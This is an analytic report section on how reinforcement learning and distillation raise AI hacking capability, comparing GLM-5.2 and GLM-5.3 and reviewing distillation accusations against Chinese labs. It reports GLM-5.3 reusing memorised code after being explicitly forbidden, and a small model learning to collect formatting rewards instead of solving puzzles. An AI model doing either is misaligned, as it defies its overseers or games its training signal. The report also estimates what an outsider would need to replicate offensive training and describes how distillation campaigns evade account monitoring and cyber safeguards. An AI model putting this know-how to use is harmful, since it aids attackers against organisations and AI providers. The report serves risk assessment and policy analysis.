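PrivEsc-LLM's average success rate was 93.3%. It succeeded in all 110 runs on eleven of the machines, but in only 2 of 10 runs on the one with the Docker weakness. In each of the eight failed runs, the agent noticed the weakness but couldn't use it to take control of the machine. Allowing 60 rounds produced only one more success.

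Gemma 4 31B, an open model nearly eight times larger, succeeded in all ten runs on that machine without any of the special training. Normann and colleagues suggest that the recipe failed to teach the small model this skill because pretraining had given it too little knowledge of Docker, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. This is the clearest support in these experiments for the view that an agent's capabilities depend more on its base model than on the training recipe.

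The evidence is thin, though. Two successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 51%. One weakness also isn't enough to judge how well skills transfer in general, because this model may be unusually bad at Docker.

The longer reinforcement learning runs support the same conclusion. All four reward designs reached their best results on new machines by step 400 of 1,000. After that, success on new machines fell, in one case from 90% to 75%, while success on training machines stayed high. The model was apparently adapting to the details of its training machines. A wider range of training machines might have fixed this, but more computing power wouldn't have.

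Muzsai and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their generated cipher puzzles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a single GPU for about 250 steps of 32 attempts each. They used only easy puzzles because, in earlier trials with hard ones, the model had learned to collect the small rewards for correct formatting instead of solving the puzzles. After training, the model solved 88% of new easy puzzles at least once in eight attempts.

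The size of this improvement is unclear because the paper gives two starting values, 35% in its introduction and 10% in its tables. The 10% figure seems to come from all 50 test puzzles, including the hard ones. The 35% figure is also more plausible for easy puzzles. At the start of training, about 10% of individual attempts succeeded, so the share of puzzles solved at least once in eight attempts could be as low as 10% only if the model always solved the same few puzzles and never any others. Even after training, the model wasn't very consistent, solving only 24% of the puzzles in at least five of eight attempts.

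On picoCTF, a set of 120 competition puzzles covering many kinds of hacking, the same trained model gained one percentage point and reached 8%. Two other versions, which had received hints during training, gained 11 points and reached 18%. These scores may understate the transfer, because the agent couldn't properly handle the files that came with 95 of the puzzles. Even a perfect solver with the same tools might not have got much beyond 21%. On a multiple-choice test about cryptography, one of the three versions improved by 15 points and the other two hardly changed. Some skill in using tools probably carried over, but it's unclear how much, because each version was trained only once and the results differed so widely.

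Because the gains are narrow, someone who wants a broadly capable attacker would need practice machines and a verifier for each kind of weakness. PrivEsc-LLM needed ten generators for a single stage of an attack. Building these generators would be the main expense, since each training run is cheap. Normann and colleagues propose training a small add-on for each skill, with all the add-ons sharing one copy of the base model. They haven't tested this, and it doesn't settle how the agent should choose between its skills in the middle of an attack, which requires the more general abilities that gpt-oss lacked.

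### From exercises to attacks on organisations

PrivEsc-LLM begins with a working account on the target machine. An attacker would first have to break in and, in most organisations, then move on to other machines. The final test also included only machines with a known weakness. An agent is easy to reward when there is always a weakness to find, but on a properly configured machine it might report weaknesses that don't exist or keep trying indefinitely. Normann and colleagues didn't measure either failure. No defenders were watching the machines, so the agent could search noisily without being caught.

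OpenAI's study also tested something closer to a complete attack, using five simulated networks, four rated easy and one medium. The agent had to link several steps, and on the medium network it also had to move between machines. Without hints, every model scored zero on these networks, including the version of gpt-oss trained for hacking. Wallace and colleagues note that even these networks are simpler than those of real companies. Practice on puzzles evidently didn't teach gpt-oss to plan a longer operation well enough to finish one. But o3 scored zero too, and both models date from 2025, so this is weak evidence about what the much stronger open models of late 2026 could do after similar training.

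These experiments include almost no comparisons with human experts, which would be the obvious way to judge danger. The closest is an earlier test in which one professional penetration tester, hired by companies to attack their own systems, solved about 75% of the twelve machines that PrivEsc-LLM later faced. The tester had seven years of experience but only about five minutes per machine. The test is a fair measure of speed on routine weaknesses, and the trained agent does well on it, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with an expert who has a week to attack a particular company. OpenAI's researchers had no human baseline for hacking, but expected that a professional could solve all five simulated networks and most of the puzzles.

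## What extra post-training did to one open base model, from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

The PrivEsc-LLM experiment used a very small model, and the gpt-oss experiment used a few hundred puzzles. In the summer of 2026, Z.ai trained a much larger open-weight model further than either experiment had trained its model, and published its scores before and after. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the two have the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

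If that is right, the two releases form a natural experiment in which the post-training changed and the base model stayed the same, so a larger base model or better pretraining data can't explain the difference between them. The comparison is therefore direct evidence on whether the base model largely determines what an agent can do.

### Z.ai's scores before and after

The table gives the hacking scores that Z.ai published, with Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5 for comparison. The technology site gmagazine reported the Mythos 5 figures from Z.ai's launch announcement.

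| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, average coverage | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in two hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

According to the *GLM-5.3* card, the ExploitBench score is the average share of the graded capabilities that the model reached on each of the 41 flaws, pooled over three revisions of each task. A model that got halfway on every flaw and never completed an attack would score 50%. The rise from 24.4% to 54.4% means that GLM-5.3 gets much further into an attack than GLM-5.2, but the score does not measure how often a model completes one.

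ExploitGym does count finished attacks, and GLM-5.3's two-hour score was more than triple GLM-5.2's. But the two models may not have been tested under the same conditions. Z.ai adjusted each model's working time for the speed at which providers usually run it, and the card gives the speeds for GLM-5.3 and two rivals but not for GLM-5.2. Its notes on all three hacking tests also name the agent software used with GLM-5.3 but don't mention GLM-5.2. Different software could explain some of the gain, but extra time is unlikely to explain most of it, because GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours and GLM-5.2 solved only 39 in six.

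CyberGym shows a much smaller improvement, partly because GLM-5.2's score left little room for one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says scores on several older hacking benchmarks are also too close to the maximum to separate strong models, and recommends ExploitBench and ExploitGym instead. But the improvement on CyberGym is still smaller when measured in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which allow a fairer comparison between easy and hard tests. GLM-5.3's odds of success were 1.6 times GLM-5.2's on CyberGym and 4 times on ExploitGym.

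CyberGym also measures an early step. An input that crashes a program may be useless to an attacker. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) cites the CyberGym paper, in which 759 crashes yielded nine confirmed new vulnerabilities after people sorted through them. GLM-5.3's narrow lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym therefore matters much less than its large deficit on the other two tests.

### Skill that grew faster than Z.ai expected

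Z.ai says it scaled up post-training with more environments, more types of environment and longer training. According to gmagazine, the company also added data on discovering vulnerabilities, expecting the model to get better at reasoning about individual flaws. Instead, the model began to plan whole attacks, from the flaw to control of the program. The *GLM-5.3* card calls this an "emergent" capability that developed faster than the company had expected.

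Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so it didn't learn to hack without any relevant training, as the word "emergent" could suggest. The surprise was how far that training carried over to exploiting vulnerabilities. That conclusion depends on Z.ai's account of its training data, because outsiders can't check whether some of the tasks already rewarded working attacks.

A general improvement at long tasks could explain much of the result. GLM-5.3 also scored higher than GLM-5.2 on three benchmarks that are not hacking tests: 88.2%, up from 81.0%, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work); 28.3%, up from 4.6%, on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0; and 42.5%, up from 19.4%, on SWE-Marathon (long software projects). As on CyberGym and ExploitGym, the gains were moderate where the model was already good and large on hard tasks.

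Getting slightly better at each step can make a model much more likely to complete a long attack. If an ExploitGym attack took 20 equally hard steps and allowed no mistakes, GLM-5.2 would have to get each step right about 84% of the time to reach its two-hour success rate of 3.3%, and GLM-5.3 would have to get each step right about 90% of the time to reach its 12.1%. Real attacks aren't this uniform, but a developer that trains a model only to program better could still make it much better at hacking.

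GLM-5.2 probably already had many of the necessary skills. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security firm Irregular, found strong technical skill in areas such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and writing custom attacks. The model did best on bounded technical tasks, three of which it solved by combining several steps and changing its approach after a failure. This fits Qu's account, in which reinforcement learning works when a model has the necessary skills but rarely combines them. By contrast, the small model PrivEsc-LLM seems to have had trouble with Docker because it lacked one of those skills.

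The ability to assemble the parts of an attack makes the change dangerous. Anthropic's security researchers made this point about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The model worried them because it could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and also combine those blocks into a complete one.

It is hard to tell from these scores whether Z.ai's training extended the range of attacks the model could carry out or only made rare successes common. The ExploitGym figures come from a single run at each task. Giving GLM-5.2 six hours instead of two is different from giving it hundreds of fresh attempts, as the pass@k studies did with their models. Either way, the increase matters for an attacker who has few chances.

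### What outside testers found

Three organisations outside Z.ai have tested GLM-5.3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published its assessment on 17 September. ilSoftware.it's *Anthropic* reports that CAISI combined results from four benchmarks using a statistical model that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each system's ability. GLM-5.3 solved 40.4% of tasks on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on OSS-Fuzz. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking that it had examined and put it about four months behind the leading US models.

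CAISI's score of 9.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym is lower than Z.ai's own scores of 12.1% in two hours and 15.0% in six. Differences in time limits or agent software could explain the gap. CAISI's score is still at least twice the 3.3% to 4.5% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.2, so Z.ai's test conditions probably don't explain the improvement, although the two organizations' figures are not strictly comparable.

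Anthropic measured how often the models produced a complete attack. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) on the ExploitBench flaws, while Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7%). Even if every attempt were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be larger than the difference, so the test gives no good reason to rank one model above the other. GLM-5.3's success rate was also far below its 54.4% coverage score in Z.ai's test, so the coverage score should not be read as a success rate.

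GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's comparison but still trails the frontier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about five months before it published the comparison, and Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures put GLM-5.3 well behind the newer Mythos 5. Anthropic's result is therefore compatible with CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag, and roughly with the lag of six to seven months that Barry calculated from Epoch AI's index of hacking tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

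Anthropic also compared the two models on an internal benchmark in which the agent has to take full control of a compiled program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and GLM-5.2 on none. This is weak evidence on its own, because if the two models were equally good, all four successes would still go to GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time. It is stronger alongside Z.ai's much larger tests, which also found GLM-5.3 better. GLM-5.3 still failed the other 96 tasks, so the benchmark remains hard for it.

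Anthropic's researchers separately used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. Kumari describes one session in which the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the victim's computer. The researchers also gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about two known browser flaws. It built a working attack after eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. The Flash result is alarming, but it isn't evidence about the extra post-training of GLM-5.2, because Flash is a different size, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

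Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it kept Mythos Preview from general release on safety grounds. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, the company's account of its tests, that GLM-5.3 "significantly" adds to what malicious actors can do, though they also acknowledge benefits for defenders. They found that people who have the weights can remove most of the model's safeguards cheaply. Z.ai has an interest in high scores, and CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI. The agreement among Anthropic, Z.ai and CAISI that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for an open-weight model is more persuasive than any one of their reports, but it doesn't settle how dangerous the model is in practice.

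### Long attacks and memorised code

Irregular's test of GLM-5.3 more closely resembled an attack on an organisation. It used CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated operations in which each stage depends on the one before. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, moving between machines and retrieving the target data. Irregular had already run GLM-5.2 on this suite and described the new result as the best it had recorded for any open-weight model, which implies that GLM-5.2 had done worse.

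GLM-5.3's result is a large step up from the trained version of gpt-oss, which scored zero on OpenAI's five simulated networks, though the tests were different and the models are about a year apart. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios "at least once", which could mean it succeeded every time on those three or had one lucky run on each. The strongest closed models did far better in Irregular's separate tests. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The sets of scenarios weren't identical.

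Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 can draw on memorized code when looking for flaws, a problem that affects many hacking benchmarks. In another test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which makes a planted flaw easier to spot. The remembered code sometimes gave the model its first clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found. Irregular has seen closed models do the same. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers explicitly forbade it.

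Memorised code makes GLM-5.3's absolute scores harder to interpret, but it affects the comparison with GLM-5.2 less. If the two models share a base, they also share whatever that base memorised in pretraining. Memorisation could then explain the improvement only if the extra training made the model memorise more code or use what it had memorised better. Both are possible. CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench all use known flaws in real software, and Z.ai's additional data on vulnerabilities may have covered some of the same programs. The previously unreported browser flaws are better evidence of real skill, since the model couldn't have memorised a report of them, although it may well have memorised the surrounding code.

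### How far to trust the comparison

Z.ai says that both models have the same base. Tests of how the models behave can't confirm this, but outsiders could check it by comparing the models' weights, which are public. Two models trained from one base usually have much more similar weights than two models pretrained separately. Z.ai would therefore run a considerable risk of being caught if the claim were false, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it.

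A bigger uncertainty is what "post-training" included. Improvement that came mostly from imitating a better hacker would have different implications from improvement through practice. The emphasis on environments suggests that practice mattered a great deal. But the *GLM-5.3* card refers readers to the February report on GLM-5 for technical details, which predates the extra training and so can't show how much each method contributed.

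However, post-training as a whole clearly had a large effect. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many attacks as GLM-5.2 from the same base model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a base model fixes an agent's abilities within a narrow range. In OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss, by contrast, specialised training hardly changed the hacking scores. GLM-5.2 had also been through extensive agent training, so a model that is already a trained agent can still have much to gain. The results may differ because Z.ai's tasks were probably much broader than OpenAI's 264 puzzles, or because its base model was about six times larger. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

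The base model may still limit what such training can achieve. Z.ai's experiment kept the base fixed, so it couldn't measure how much the base contributed, and the same training might have done little for a 4-billion-parameter model. Other developers were also improving their models by every available method. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, placed GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models, and estimates for GLM-5.3 fall in the same range. The estimates for the two models use different indices, but they suggest that the extra training did more to keep Z.ai from falling further behind than to close the gap.

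### What an outsider still lacked

In the two months between the releases, an outsider could have tried to make the same improvement. SemiAnalysis notes in its technical summary of the two models that GLM-5.2's weights and slime, Z.ai's training framework, were both available under permissive licences. The GLM-5 report explained the general method. The outsider would still have needed compute, environments, suitable tasks and people who could run the training.

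Neither the model card nor the GLM-5 report gives the compute Z.ai used for this reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot say what a copy would cost. The minimum hardware is easier to estimate. A common rule of thumb for ordinary training is 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 743 billion parameters would need about 12 terabytes, the combined memory of roughly 85 H200 GPUs. Generating attempts would take additional GPUs. Prime Intellect had 512 H200s for INTELLECT-3. Mind Lab's work with 64 GPUs on a trillion-parameter model suggests that training only a small add-on would take far fewer GPUs, though nobody has shown that this would reproduce Z.ai's gains.

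Long attempts also raise the cost. GLM-5.3-Flash cost Anthropic's researchers about $2.55 per hour of work. At that rate, 100,000 two-hour attempts would cost about $510,000, and the full-sized model would cost more. A seven-figure budget would cover a run of that size, but Z.ai may have used several times as many attempts. Z.ai reports that improvements to its software more than doubled the speed of its reinforcement learning, and SemiAnalysis puts the speedup at over 2.3 times. An outsider whose version of slime lacked those improvements would need up to 2.3 times as much GPU time for the same number of attempts.

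It's less clear whether a lack of training environments would hold an imitator back. Z.ai built more than 10,000 for GLM-5 and later added more, but the model card doesn't give the number added. KrASIA reports that they cover whole workflows as well as isolated programming exercises. Outsiders could rebuild some with the published method, and companies such as Bugcrowd sell others. It's unclear how many an imitator would need, since Z.ai hasn't shown how the model's hacking scores changed as the number of environments grew.

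Z.ai hasn't disclosed the size or sources of its vulnerability data, or how much of the total training used it. An outsider could start with public benchmarks. If GLM-5.2 had the same 77.2% chance of success on every CyberGym task, about 87% of groups of eight attempts would be useful for training. At ExploitGym's 3.3%, about 24% would be. Both figures are too high, because success rates vary from task to task, but they suggest that it could work to train on finding flaws first and exploiting them later. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so it could help between those two stages.

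An outsider could therefore probably have begun this training with public tasks, but finishing it would have been harder. GLM-5.2 could already solve most of CyberGym, ExploitBench is very small, and an outsider who trained on both would need new tests to measure the result. Z.ai may well have had a larger advantage in tasks than in algorithms.

Staff are the hardest input to compare. The *GLM-5.3* card credits the GLM-5 report to more than 180 people, including those who worked on pretraining, but doesn't give the size of the team behind the extra post-training. That team had built slime and trained earlier versions of the model, so they knew many of its faults. Their employer was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to CAISI. Prime Intellect's success with an older Zhipu base is only a partial guide, because that work didn't cover the long agent tasks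 on which GLM-5.3 improved most.

Z.ai also wrote the recipe. It would have had the same knowledge without publishing the GLM-5 report or releasing slime, so its success doesn't show how much publication helps others. Testing that would require an outside team to try to produce a similar improvement from GLM-5.2 and the public material. Z.ai's comparison with other developers is only weak evidence. Apart from GLM-5.3 and the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, every model with an ExploitBench score on the card got 40% or less, including models from other large Chinese developers. Those companies had the skills and hardware to use Z.ai's public work, but they were building their own models and may not have tried. Two months is also a short time for a project of this size.

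Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights after a short delay for safety testing, and an attacker could then get the results of the training without repeating it. Hugging Face's page for the model shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions that need less memory, and three versions that other people have trained further, though it wouldn't show versions trained privately.

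## Training on the recorded work of stronger models

Imitating a stronger model takes much less trial and error than reinforcement learning, and less infrastructure, but someone must already have a stronger model to imitate. It therefore matters to an outsider how much of GLM-5.3's improvement came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

### How one agent learns from another's attempts

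The developer has the stronger model, called the teacher, attempt each task several times and throws away the attempts that fail the verifier's check. The weaker model, called the student, then trains on the remaining trajectories. At each step, it sees everything the teacher had seen and learns to give a higher probability to what the teacher did next. Training minimises

loss = − Σₜ log π(teacher's action at step t | what the teacher had seen)

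where π is the student's probability. As in reinforcement learning, output from the environment serves only as context.

Training on a stronger model's recorded work is close to reinforcement learning, which updates a model by advantage × ∇ log π(its own actions). Imitation replaces the model's own actions with the teacher's and fixes the advantage at 1, so the student can learn from a success it has never produced. If the student would succeed once in 1,000 attempts and the teacher succeeds once in five, the first success takes an average of 1,000 attempts with reinforcement learning and five with imitation. The developer can also reuse the recording to train the next student.

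Demonstrations can be very cheap. PrivEsc-LLM was trained on 2,000 successful attacks. At the costs per success that the TU Wien team measured on its test machines, generating that many would cost about $10 with the open-weight teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and about $350 with Claude Opus 4.7.

Imitation still requires tasks that the teacher can solve and a way to recognise success. A flawed verifier lets some bad examples through, but it does less damage than in reinforcement learning because the teacher isn't being trained to exploit the flaws. The developer also doesn't need to run sandboxes while the student trains, which removes much of the work that frameworks such as slime automate. Cyber-Zero didn't need working targets even to collect its examples.

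### How much information a demonstration carries

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information. If attempts succeed with probability p, the average per attempt is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when half of the attempts succeed, but only 0.08 bits at a 1% success rate and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. Rewards are therefore least informative on the tasks a weak model rarely completes, which are the ones where it most needs help.

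Each token the teacher wrote in a demonstration carries −log₂ π bits of information, where π is the probability the student would have given it. A step therefore carries more information the less likely the student was to take it, and almost none if the student would have taken it anyway. If a successful trajectory contains 20,000 of the teacher's tokens and the student gives each one an 80% probability, the trajectory carries about 6,400 bits, as much as roughly 80,000 pass-or-fail rewards at a 1% success rate.

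This comparison overstates the advantage of imitation. Many of those bits concern phrasing, file names or the order of harmless commands, while the reward measures only whether the attempt worked. Reinforcement learning can also train a model on the full record of its own successes, although these contain only actions it could already produce. The calculation explains why imitation can teach a lot from a few hundred examples, but it doesn't predict which method will produce the better agent.

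### Experiments that separate imitation from practice

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained several small models on the same mathematics questions by distillation or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave better single-attempt scores in almost every case. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either method alone, though the researchers only had the resources to test this combination on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

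But distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did when k was large. Javaheri and colleagues explain this by the loss, which heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher does. The student therefore spreads its probability over many of the teacher's approaches and makes more mistakes. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on the approaches that work. If this is right, imitation can avoid the limit Yue and colleagues described, because it brings new solutions within reach before reinforcement learning makes them reliable.

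Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because even small base models can already solve many standard problems. For agents that use software tools, *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning brings smaller and less stable gains without a supervised stage first than with one. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports a larger gap on reasoning tests, where one student model averaged about 81% when three passes of imitation came before reinforcement learning, and about 72% when reinforcement learning started from scratch, even with some imitation mixed into the objective.

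The contributions of imitation and reinforcement learning vary widely. Imitation produced most of the gain in PrivEsc-LLM, but in T1, the command-line agent, reinforcement learning added slightly more than imitation. In SWE-Master, reinforcement learning added little to an agent that was already good at repairing software. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning adds less when the agent has already learned from good demonstrations, but these projects differ in too many ways to test this.

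Some of the gain from a supervised stage doesn't come from a teacher. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, the developers ran Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct ten times on each of a set of software-repair tasks, then trained it for one pass on its own 6,548 successful attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 11% to about 20%. The original model had mainly struggled to follow instructions, which led to badly formatted commands, and the developers excluded turns with formatting errors from the training loss. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from better use of the tools. When an experiment trains a student only on a stronger model's successes, researchers can mistake this kind of gain for the transfer of a new skill.

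### Where imitation falls short

A student model can learn what expert work looks like without learning the judgement behind it. For example, the teacher may run an unusual command because of a small clue in an earlier error message, and the student may copy the command in similar-looking situations without having learned to notice the clue. Practice tasks that resemble the demonstrations won't reveal this problem, so tests on new kinds of task matter. Models trained on the security datasets did pass a version of this test. Cyber-Zero's students improved on real puzzles even though a language model had invented the command output in their training data.

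The student is also weak at recovering from its own mistakes. Successful demonstrations mostly show the situations that a competent agent gets into, so a student that has deleted the wrong file or crashed a service has few examples to follow. Suppose it makes a mistake on 2% of the steps in a 50-step task. It finishes 36% of the time if every mistake is fatal, and 61% of the time if it can recover from half of them. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, better recovery was the main advantage of agents trained with reinforcement learning, and it may be a large part of what practice adds after imitation.

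Developers can also train on failed attempts. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge each step of the failures. They left the bad steps in the record but didn't train the student to reproduce them, so it could learn how to continue after an error. On SWE-bench Verified, this improved the repair rate by 3.7%, to 32.2%, compared with a 2.4% improvement from discarding the failures. The extra gain is modest, but hard tasks produce many more failures than successes, so using failures could greatly increase the supply of training data.

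The teacher's ability limits what a student can learn by copying, but a student can still outperform its teacher. The Cyber-Zero student did better overall than its teacher, DeepSeek-V3, after learning only from successful attempts, during many of which the teacher had received hints. A student can therefore approach what its teacher manages with retries and help, which may be well above the teacher's average. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further. But there is little to copy from a teacher no better than the student, which may be why OpenAI's researchers gained so little from fine-tuning gpt-oss on an earlier model's successes.

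### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

Large-scale distillation became the subject of a political dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is one request and the model's response, so a single agent trajectory may contain dozens. In September, Anthropic accused seven laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

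| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
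| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No number given |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No number given |

The September figures can't serve as a ranking because the periods they cover differ too much. Anthropic had made a separate claim about Alibaba in June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes that claim as 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two totals shouldn't be added.

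In February, Anthropic cited IP addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata as evidence. It says some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These claims are fairly specific, and Anthropic says industry partners saw some of the same activity. But it described the evidence without publishing the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check whether it blamed the right companies or counted correctly.

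The numbers also don't show how much the accused laboratories' models improved. Anthropic says that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It adds that a distilled model can help someone acquire dangerous cyber or biological capabilities even if the exchanges contain little on those subjects. If so, filtering out security questions wouldn't prevent the spread of hacking skill. However, Anthropic gives no scores or experimental details that would let others assess this claim.

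The accusation most relevant to hacking concerns Z.ai. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM-5.3 the company's researchers built capture-the-flag tasks from public vulnerability datasets, had the top model of another US laboratory solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. If this is accurate, some of the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from imitating a closed model that was better at hacking. Anthropic doesn't say how many demonstrations Z.ai collected or how much they helped. GLM-5.3 also improved greatly on long tasks unrelated to security, so imitation of hacking is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

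OpenAI has made similar accusations. In a February letter to a US congressional committee, it described DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). It also said that Chinese companies had moved on to combining generated data with large-scale cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning. At the end of September, it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

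US officials went further on 8 September in an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names six companies, calls distillation the core of their development strategy, and says they carry it out "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also disputes DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, saying the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data.

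The advisory says that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to help train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and the advisory itself dates R1's release to early 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but the error is a reason for caution about the details. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. When US officials made distillation claims about K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

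China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless" and a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*) that the ministry describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatens countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate but objects to the use of fake accounts and the breach of its terms, so the ministry's defense of the technique does not address the alleged fraud.

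Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond to requests for comment sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. But Javaheri and colleagues note that the first accusations against DeepSeek, in early 2025, drew published rebuttals. American laboratories have a commercial interest in the dispute, and Computer Weekly points out that they are also widely accused of training on other people's data without permission.

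Chinese laboratories probably collected a great deal of output from American models, given the number of separate accusers and the detail in Anthropic's reports. It is much less certain how far their own models depend on that output. These laboratories have large research staffs and train their own base models, so the accusations are weak evidence about what a smaller organisation could achieve by the same method.

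### Detection, account checks and hidden reasoning

Providers look for collection campaigns by monitoring how accounts are used. Signs include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that reach maximum usage almost immediately, and groups of accounts whose activity is coordinated, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together. It may also require proof of identity, for example from accounts that seem to operate in countries where it doesn't offer its service.

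Limits on individual accounts aren't enough to stop developers from collecting a stronger model's outputs. At its peak, Alibaba allegedly sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account, which would stand out unless the account belonged to a heavy user of coding agents. But Moonshot allegedly spread almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days across 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. Developers can also get around identity checks by using stolen credentials or buying transcripts from resellers, both of which Anthropic describes.

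A small collection of hacking demonstrations would be even harder to spot. CTF-Dojo kept 486 successful attempts of up to 40 turns each, or fewer than 20,000 exchanges. Failed attempts would add to this, but the smallest campaign in Anthropic's February statement involved 150,000 exchanges. The content of the requests may reveal such a collector more easily than their number. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to collect hacking skill from Fable and gave up because the model's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker, so one company's safeguards only delayed the collection.

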